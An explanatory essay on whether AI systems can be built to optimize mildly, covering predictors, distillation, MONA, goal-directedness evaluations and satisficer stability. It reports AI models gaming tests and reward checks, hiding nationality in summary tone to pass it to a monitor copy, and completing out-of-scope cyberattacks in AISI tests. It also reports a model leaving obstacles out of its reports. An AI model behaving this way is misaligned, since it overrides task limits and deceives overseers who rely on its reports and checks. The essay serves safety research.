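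Training might still produce a network that predicts well but has a hidden goal. The 2025 paper argues that this is unlikely because each extra bit in a theory halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This argument is weaker than it looks because a theory that explains human behaviour already has to describe agents with goals, and it might need few extra bits to reuse one of those descriptions. The paper acknowledges that the problem needs more research.

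The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, mainly because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers in a coordinated way. As a simplified example, suppose this required 30 particular errors, and an untrained network had an independent 50% chance of making each one. Only about one network in a billion would make all 30. If nothing in training favours that combination, it should remain rare. But a single misconception could cause all 30 errors, which would make the combination far more common.

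The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper also lists requirements for the labelling software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and LawZero says the assumptions would benefit from empirical tests. The proposal is a serious argument that developers can strongly optimize a system for accuracy, but it doesn't yet show that the system would be as capable as today's models.

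### Asking a predictor for a plan that works

Even a predictor with no goals can supply a dangerous plan if a user asks for one that succeeds. The user might ask, "Given that a plan cured this cancer, what was the plan?" By Bayes' rule, the answer follows the distribution

P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

When a predictor is conditioned on success, no plan becomes more than 1/P(success) times as likely as before, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q equal to P(success). If only one plan in a trillion would work, that limit is too loose to be useful. The user gets the kind of plan that a search through a trillion candidates would find, even though the predictor has no goals.

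The wording of the question matters too. Suppose one plan in a million cures the disease, while one in 10,000 leads to a false report of a cure. If the user asks which plan came before a report of a cure, 99% of the time the answer will be a plan that led to a false report. The Scientist AI's labels help because they let the user ask about a cure instead of a report of one.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues conceded that asking for plans might mimic reward maximization, and warned that a goal that is hard to achieve within the safety rules might lead to plans that exploit loopholes in them. Part of their reply is to check each answer with a second copy of the predictor. In the 2026 version, the check compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor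 estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the check finds a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

How well such a check works depends on how many of the plans it receives are dangerous. Suppose it blocks 99% of dangerous plans and no safe ones. If one working plan in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in 100,000 of the plans that pass will be dangerous. If 999 in 1,000 are dangerous, about 91% of the plans that pass will be dangerous. Raemon's argument about curing cancer implies that very hard tasks may be closer to the second case.

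For research, Bengio and colleagues would have the system estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. It would then pick one at random, with more informative experiments more likely to be picked, instead of looking for the single best plan. People would carry out or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data. This approach suits a laboratory that can make progress through many useful experiments, but it is much less help to someone who needs one extraordinary plan.

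The user may also want a system that acts. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt the approach would be that technically solid in practice. The 2026 theorem concerns harm that originates in the predictor, so it wouldn't by itself show that an agent is safe if surrounding code chooses actions for their predicted results.

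### Imitating a system that got results

Imitation also does not reward results, because it scores a model on how closely its output matches an example. Distillation is a form of imitation in which a model, usually a small one, learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version practised on problems and was rewarded for correct results, as R1-Zero had been. The other learned to reproduce solutions by R1, DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, which has 671 billion parameters. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the distilled model averaged 71.55% across the tests and the other model 58.45%, so the distilled model made nearly a third fewer errors. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 72.6% with one attempt and 83.3% when it took the most common of 64 answers.

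The advantage isn't always so large. The French company Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, which averaged 60.71% with distillation and 58.91% with reinforcement learning alone. The two companies used different teachers and training methods, so the results don't show why the gap was so much smaller.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that small models can carry out good reasoning strategies but have trouble discovering them. This fits how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. With a worked solution from R1, the small model doesn't have to discover the strategy itself. But reinforcement learning can still help a small model a lot. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way clearly outperformed GPT-4o on the AIME.

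DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen models without a reward for results, but they learned from R1, which needed one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that R1's training included reinforcement learning, and that the distilled models learned from about 800,000 samples selected with R1. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, DeepSeek also discarded solutions with wrong answers. Developers had therefore selected for results twice before the small models' training began, first by rewarding R1 and then by filtering the solutions. Similarly, Stockfish had already done the searching for the chess transformer that plays without a search tree.

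The experiment therefore shows that developers can move optimization to an earlier stage, but it doesn't show that they can do without it. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Moving the optimization does help with safety, because developers can inspect a fixed set of solutions before a student learns from them, and the student is not rewarded for inventing new ways to cheat.

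But a student could learn to cheat from its teacher. On hard coding problems, most of the teacher's solutions that pass the tests may be cheats, and imitation training would reward the student for reproducing them. Keeping only the solutions that pass would make the problem worse, but a reviewer who recognized the cheats could remove them. Even a few examples might matter, since LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training a model on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes it more likely to behave that way. DeepSeek's comparison measured correct answers, so it doesn't show how much cheating passes from teacher to student.

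### Approving each step

A process-based objective scores the steps of a task instead of the result, as a teacher does when marking every line of a proof. Developers can train AI systems this way, but scoring steps isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores from a whole task, so it can teach a system to take a first step that looks acceptable and makes a high score on a later step easier to get.

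Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove that incentive. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". When an ordinary system chooses an action, training credits the action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. MONA credits the action with only its immediate reward and an approval score. To set the approval score, a supervisor judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to. The system can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight has to come from the supervisor.

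In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. One problem asked for a program that decides whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. A model could write ten correct tests that all use triangles with two equal sides, then pass them with a program that always answers yes.

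The first score counted a tenth as much as the second. The table shows how training would credit the choice of tests, without discounting, if an honest program passed 70% of varied tests.

| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for the tests, ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credit for the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

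Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives trivial and non-trivial tests the same credit, while still rewarding the model for writing a program that passes the tests.

In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write overly simple tests. That model earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on separate tests that it never saw. Both models had the same scoring information, so the improvement came from limiting how far ahead the model was trained to optimize. However, the researchers had told the model to start as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can block this kind of cheating, but not that the cheating is common in ordinary training.

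A second experiment shows that MONA can lower a model's performance. A model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve them using only its summaries. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, such as by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. The MONA model didn't do this, so it scored lower, at roughly the best level possible without nationality. The designers wanted to prevent the model from using nationality, but the same restriction would also prevent it from learning a useful strategy that the supervisor didn't understand.

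MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries. At the extreme, the supervisor waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. A model might also learn to make its actions sound better than they are, because it gains from persuading the supervisor. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the supervisor to judge, and nobody knows how small that would be for a system much more capable than people.

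How much capability is lost by using MONA depends on the supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval scores and the optimization are both perfect. If the scores instead measure how well an expert would do after each action, the system does at least as well as the expert. It can also do better than a perfect imitation of the expert, because it can choose a better action at each step.

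But a system trained with MONA would have difficulty finding a move like the 37th in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, and a supervisor who agreed with them would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks it prevents are still limited.

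Developers can also compromise by letting training look a few steps ahead. In a simple simulated world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. When the approval scores were less accurate, an agent had to look further ahead to do the job at all, but even with quite inaccurate scores, the agent did the job well without cheating under some settings.

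### Which tasks need a reward for results?

Marklund and colleagues, who proved the theorems about how much information a safe objective needs, object to these proposals on more general grounds. They argue that the great promise of superintelligence is to do things people don't know how to do, and that this relies on rewarding outcomes. For example, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

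The objection is strongest against imitation, because someone or something has to produce the examples. A student might combine what it learned from several teachers or make fewer careless mistakes than any of them, but its training doesn't reward it for finding a strategy none of them used. If no teacher can do the job, the first solution has to come from another kind of training.

The objection is too strong when applied to prediction. Bengio and colleagues point to AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins, which have advanced biology without acting as agents. People couldn't reliably work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, but laboratories had measured many shapes, and a network could learn from those. In general, a system trained to predict can exceed human ability when the answers to enough similar problems are already known from observation.

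A supervisor who approves or rejects steps may recognize a good step they couldn't have thought of. An engineer might approve an unfamiliar design after checking the calculations, and a mathematician might see why an unexpected lemma is useful. The objection holds when even a well-equipped supervisor can't tell a brilliant step from a mistake until much later.

A reward for results is therefore hardest to replace when no one can demonstrate the task, existing data doesn't cover it, and no one can judge the steps in advance. A new strategy for a company in an unfamiliar market might meet all three conditions. Most of the work of curing cancer probably doesn't, since researchers can use prediction to find promising molecules and can review each trial's design. But if the cure depends on a decade-long programme that every expert would reject at the start, researchers are unlikely to find it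 unless someone selects plans by their results.

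## Do more capable models pursue goals more strongly?

Capability and strong goal pursuit might rise together in the models companies build, even if a better design could separate them. Soares expected this because he thought a system able to finish long projects would also look as if it wanted things. Testing his prediction requires measuring capability and goal pursuit separately. If researchers measure goal pursuit by how often a model succeeds, the more capable model will score higher even if it doesn't pursue the goal more strongly.

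### Skill that a model doesn't use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal. They first test the skills that a task requires, one at a time. From the results they predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and they treat any shortfall as unused ability:

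goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

A model that uses all its relevant skill scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The tasks involve stacking virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading of each, a model would judge an 8 cm block taller than a 9 cm one about 20% of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each would cut that to less than 0.1%.

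Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model measures by asking it for the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts that a model's towers will average 17.3 cm, but they average 16.5 cm. The model gained 1.5 cm over random choice when the prediction was 2.3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65. A model that measures less accurately, with a prediction of 16.5 cm, would score 1 for building the same towers.

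Another task gives the model the heights and asks it to plan two towers as close to equal in height as possible. A longer version also requires the model to build them, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The hardest version also withholds the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most did not use their full ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote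 that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are the clearest examples of models being more skilled without being more goal-directed. Both were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their extra skill at building lowered their goal-directedness scores. Across the eight models, Everitt and colleagues found no strong relationship between skill and goal-directedness. However, the models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on every task, which suggests that the measure captures something stable.

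Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its skills predicted.

A shortfall might also reflect a lack of ability, if the model has trouble combining skills. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the whole task. The length of the text didn't explain the drop either. But developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that skips measurements is balancing the user's goal against brevity.

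A larger problem is that Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Developers train such models heavily on results, which Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to strengthen goal pursuit. The two highest-scoring models were also among the newest of the eight tested. The experiment is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring goal-directedness, but it provides little evidence about today's agents.

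*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that repeated failure may come from a lack of ability. The agent it tested coped with changes to the environment that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that required intermediate steps. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled a goal did affect its behaviour.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

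A model's failures can also provide evidence about its goals. A model that strongly pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same way, while a model with no stable goal should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Incoherence" is the paper's term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong option, to 1, for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

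The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with automated tests. In every setting, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When models attempted the same question repeatedly, the attempts that ran longer than usual were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

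Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers think the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. They conclude that failures of advanced AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

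Their measure doesn't support such a broad conclusion. RobertM, who writes on the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model could make almost no errors and still count as highly incoherent. The scoring for SWE-bench has exactly this property. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared error is 1 − p on average, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence is therefore

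p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

If a model's pass rate on the test rises from 20% to 90%, its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9, even though it now does what the user wants far more reliably. With many tests, incoherence is an average of the pass rates, weighted toward the tests the model fails more often.

RobertM also argues that bias can come from inability. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment erred because they couldn't follow the procedure, not because they had a wrong goal. He disputes the emphasis on size too, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, consistency improved with size in four of five groups of questions.

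The researchers replied under RobertM's post, accepting that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications. They revised their blog post but defended the paper. They think even a powerful model would be less dangerous if its remaining errors were inconsistent, because it wouldn't pursue the same wrong goal from one run to the next. They also consider the effect of task length much more robust than the effect of model size.

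*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A short argument might make only two of four answers seem plausible, while a long one could be made to support any of the four. The extra variation would then come from the questions. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

The results are evidence against the idea that models' mistakes on hard tasks mostly come from one hidden goal. They don't show that models pursue their assigned goals more weakly as they improve, and METR's time horizons suggest that models can now keep working toward a goal for much longer. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will more precisely do what its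 training rewarded.

### Persistence, adaptability and coding

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Brown, Du Toit et al., NeurIPS workshop, 2025) presents simple tests of persistence, adaptability and what the paper calls dexterity, designed to predict how agents will do on long tasks. Agents' scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One test of about ten steps also predicted performance on many tests that take hundreds of steps.

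This result is consistent with the view that capable agents are the ones that keep going and find ways around obstacles, but it could also arise because a model trained with more data and computation will probably do better at everything. If general ability had a correlation of 0.975 with each of two tests, the tests would have a correlation of about 0.95 with each other, even if neither skill contributed to the other. So a developer couldn't infer from this result that making an agent less persistent would make it worse at coding.

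The size of the correlation is uncertain too. With only six models, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 would run from about 0.60 to 0.99, and picking the highest result from several tests overstates the correlation. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars. They also treat persistence and adaptability as capabilities, whereas Everitt and colleagues tried to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses that ability.

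### Does a model trained on a reward come to want it?

Even if stronger training makes models pursue goals more strongly, the goal may not be the reward used in training. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model hard on a reward doesn't by itself make the model pursue that reward. Quintin Pope, another researcher, agrees.

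GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, applies the reward only after an attempt is over and strengthens whatever produced a success. If the model succeeded because it checked its arithmetic, it will check its arithmetic more often. A desire for reward would grow only if it had already helped to produce the success.

OpenAI put enormous effort into reducing GPT-3's prediction error, but GPT-3 itself doesn't act to lower it. If a user asked it to choose its own training text, it wouldn't choose the text that is easiest to predict. Similarly, the human visual system learns to reduce prediction errors, yet people don't spend their lives in dark rooms, where there would be little to mispredict.

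This is good evidence that strong training needn't make a model pursue a high training score. It is weaker evidence about agents, because GPT-3 learned from text it couldn't affect, so no attempt to influence its score could have succeeded and been reinforced. An agent trained on the results of its actions can find ways to raise its score by chance, and training will reinforce them.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains a possible reply, although he didn't write it as one. He asks how much "slack" training leaves, meaning how much room a model has to earn less reward than it could. He compares low slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to a firm whose employees can drink martinis at lunch. If slack is low, a model with motives that reduce its reward even slightly is unlikely to survive training.

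The soft cap described by Marklund and colleagues, which weights each policy by e^(λ × its score), gives a rough idea of how this works. Suppose a curious model earns an average reward of 0.99 because it occasionally explores, while a model that pursues only reward earns 1.00. If both start out equally likely, the curious model has a 27% chance of being selected when λ is 100, but only about a 0.005% chance when λ is 1,000. Real training gradually adjusts one network rather than choosing between finished ones, but strong pressure can still magnify the effect of small differences in reward.

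Low slack doesn't help distinguish motives that earn the same reward. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in an environment where nothing else is gold. However hard they train it, a model that wants any gold object earns as much as one that wants coins. To tell the two apart, the developers would have to add something like a gold cupcake to the environment and make it easier to reach than a coin. So low slack favours goals that match the reward during training, and wanting the reward itself is only one of them.

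Carlsmith doesn't know how much slack training leaves, meaning how much room a model has to depart from its reward. In 2023 he suspected that reinforcement learning left more slack than pretraining did, and that developers could reduce it by training longer and on more data. He leaned towards wanting less slack, because developers could then be more confident about what kind of model they would get. He saw no good reason to expect a model with slack to depart from its reward in the direction its developers wanted.

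Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* claims that models increasingly act as if they want to score well. For example, they write code that recognizes particular test cases, train on test data and play down problems in their work. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests fits this description. But Redwood Research calls the behaviour "still somewhat incoherent". A model with a habit of exploiting tests would also behave in much the same way as a model that wants a high score.

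One way to distinguish a model that pursues a high score from one that acts out of habit would be to change what earns the score. Redwood Research expects the first kind of model to adapt after very little training, or even after reading a description of the new scoring rule, if it trusts the description. A habit should take longer to change.

### Acting outside the assigned scope

Breaking the limits of a task to finish it is more direct evidence that an agent is pushing hard towards a result. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests of three OpenAI models for this behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of simulated security tests, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

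AISI tested Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. When the model asked for permission, it received an automated reply to use its best judgement. AISI later tightened the instructions to restrict the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI says the test's main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it notices that its environment is simulated.

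The newer model is also more capable. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another AISI test, in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This makes the out-of-scope rates harder to interpret, because completing an attack takes ability as well as a willingness to try. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 97.3% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, they would complete attacks in 29.2% and 6.3% of runs, despite being equally willing to try. However, AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so greater ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference in rates.

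OpenAI's own tests of the same two models suggest the opposite. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour with Astra as with Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was significantly less likely to take excessive access or get around controls in realistic office and browsing tasks. The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites two larger improvements, including one in a honeypot test, which deliberately tempts the model to misbehave.

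| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 73 in 54,218 tasks | 34 in 54,218 tasks |
| Followed misaligned instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Misbehaved in the ExploitGym honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |

The drop from 73 flags to 34 is too large to be explained by chance, but flags for milder misbehaviour were almost exactly as common in both models. Socket adds that Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. The critical essay points out that the improvement was much smaller in realistic settings than in the honeypot, and argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without removing their cause. That would explain the pattern, but so would a general improvement that happened to be greatest in the tests where Sol did worst.

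Neither set of results isolates the effect of capability. OpenAI changed Astra's pretraining data and how it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning, partly to keep the model within its authorized scope. Astra's better results on coding tasks are therefore evidence that a developer can make a model more capable while reducing its overreach. AISI's results suggest that the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of task, at least with the classifiers off.

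Comparisons between companies are harder still. AISI investigated a separate cyber test in which agents could reach the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took two. A single run could include several actions, so these counts don't show how often each model overreached.

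OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't fit a steady trend in either direction. It broke into AISI's simulated network in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz therefore suspects that it behaves worse than GPT-6 Astra despite the similar scores.

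## Would a restrained system stay restrained, and would developers build one?

A company that builds a useful system that optimizes only mildly could still lose the benefit of that restraint. The system could stop being restrained, or build another system that isn't. The company could also give up on restraint because a competitor is selling a system that optimizes more strongly.

### A lazy system with a hard-working servant

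In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that restraint is unlikely to last. They distinguish laziness from having modest wishes. Someone who claims to have no great ambitions might still agree to wipe out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do the work. That person has a large wish but has always found it too much trouble to pursue. A more intelligent system can do more with the same effort, so it will find fewer things too much trouble.

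Their main example is a very lazy person who could create a servant to do all the work from then on. Even someone who doesn't much mind work might find creating the servant about as easy as doing the job. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page in the same material, adds that a lazy AI system might cure its own laziness if it found an easy enough way.

Developers could try to train a system to be lazy by penalizing it for doing more than a task requires, or for persisting too long with a difficult problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could make a model behave lazily in ordinary cases, but they predict that the training would be only a "surface patch" and would fail by the time the system was capable enough to cure cancer.

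### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong made a more formal version of the argument in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough, whereas a maximizer looks for the best one. Armstrong's satisficer has a target of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. With U for the score and E for its expected value, he starts from

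E[U | some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | some agent satisfices U]

A satisficer can reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, which a satisficer does not always do. This is the easier route when changing itself is simple and the plan for reaching the target directly is complicated.

One reader gave a case in which the satisficer has to change to meet its target. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

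The example works because nine is the best average anyone can get in this game. With a target of eight, Sally would have no reason to change. A satisficer therefore has a reason to become a maximizer only when its usual way of choosing falls short of its target. This would rarely happen in routine office work, but it could happen on the hard tasks that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, where few plans work.

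Another reader pointed out that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she chooses a whole strategy in advance, because she can plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this as support for his view, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. But it does so only when no other strategy meets the target. With an easier target, it would still have many acceptable strategies.

A designer could instead cap the score itself, so that a tenth paperclip adds nothing. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. A capped score removes this oddity by making the gamble almost worthless. But the agent can still try extremely hard, like the car painter in Arbital, because it can always make success slightly more certain.

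### Indifference is not a motive

Armstrong's title claims that satisficers want to become maximizers, but except in cases like Sally's, his argument shows only that they don't object to becoming maximizers. In Arbital's more careful account, satisficing is reflectively consistent, meaning that a satisficer approves of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may approve equally of building a maximizer.

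A system that is indifferent among acceptable plans can still be dangerous, depending on how it chooses among them. If each plan is equally likely to be chosen, and one in 10,000 creates a maximizer, the system has a 63% chance of creating one within 10,000 decisions. The maximizer may then be impossible to remove. If the system instead draws its plans from what people would ordinarily propose, such a plan might come up once in a billion decisions, and the risk over 10,000 decisions would be one in 100,000. A quantilizer limits how much likelier any plan becomes relative to those ordinary proposals, which is why it is less likely to turn itself into a maximizer than a system that gives every acceptable plan an equal chance.

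A system that prefers the least effort, by contrast, has a positive reason to delegate. *Laziness in AI*, an informal proposal, would penalize a system for hard work, especially in the near future. Half of the system's possible score would depend on staying below a work threshold in the first hour, a quarter on doing so in the second, and so on. After three hours below the threshold, it would have secured 87.5% of that score. Unless the penalty also counted any helper's work, the scheme would reward the system for creating the servant that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

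An agent has more reason to delegate when delegating takes little effort. For a coding agent with a small bug to fix, training a new AI system would be far more work than fixing the bug, but starting another copy of an existing model may take a single command. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by controlling which models an agent can start and what those models may do, without changing the agent's motives. This protection would weaken if the agent could easily build a powerful model by itself.

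### Is pushing hard the simpler structure?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the servant as a simplified illustration of their main reason, which is harder to convey and concerns the internal structure of planning. They think "push on reality in this direction" is simpler and more stable than a rule to push a little, build nothing that pushes harder, and not try too hard to push by exactly the right amount. Training would therefore tend to find the simpler structure, and a system that reflected on itself and changed would tend to return to it.

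They base this prediction on lessons from past research and don't give a theorem or an experiment. The claim is plausible because the restrained rule needs several exceptions, and a clever system can look for gaps between them. But a quantilizer can be described in only three steps, and it lacks the flaw that makes satisficers unstable. So a mild system can have a short description, though nobody has shown that training would find it.

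Evidence from training can also outweigh the advantage of a simpler structure. Suppose the restrained structure takes 20 more bits to describe than the unrestrained one, which makes it about a million times less likely before training. If an unrestrained system would fail each relevant training example half the time, 20 independent examples would cancel that disadvantage. But relevant examples are hard to find. Developers can test whether a model keeps polishing a finished report, but they can't safely give it a real chance to build a far more powerful successor.

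Evidence from today's models doesn't settle the question either. Everitt and colleagues found that models leave some of their skill unused, which looks like laziness, but the models showed no sign of protecting that laziness. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about systems much more intelligent than people, and nobody has direct evidence about such systems.

### Seeking power without maximizing

Even a system that stays mild might seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends earlier theorems about power-seeking in optimal agents to many other kinds of agents. The results depend on retargetability, which means that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the system from one kind of outcome to another.

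They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, so a player who maximizes value dies in those two and survives in the other four, twice as many.

A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 dies in one-third of cases on average, the same rate as the maximizer. Death is acceptable in four of the six orders, and the satisficer chooses it half the time in those. A system that picks one of the three outcomes at random also dies one-third of the time. Survival is more likely because it keeps more outcomes available, and weaker optimization doesn't change how many there are.

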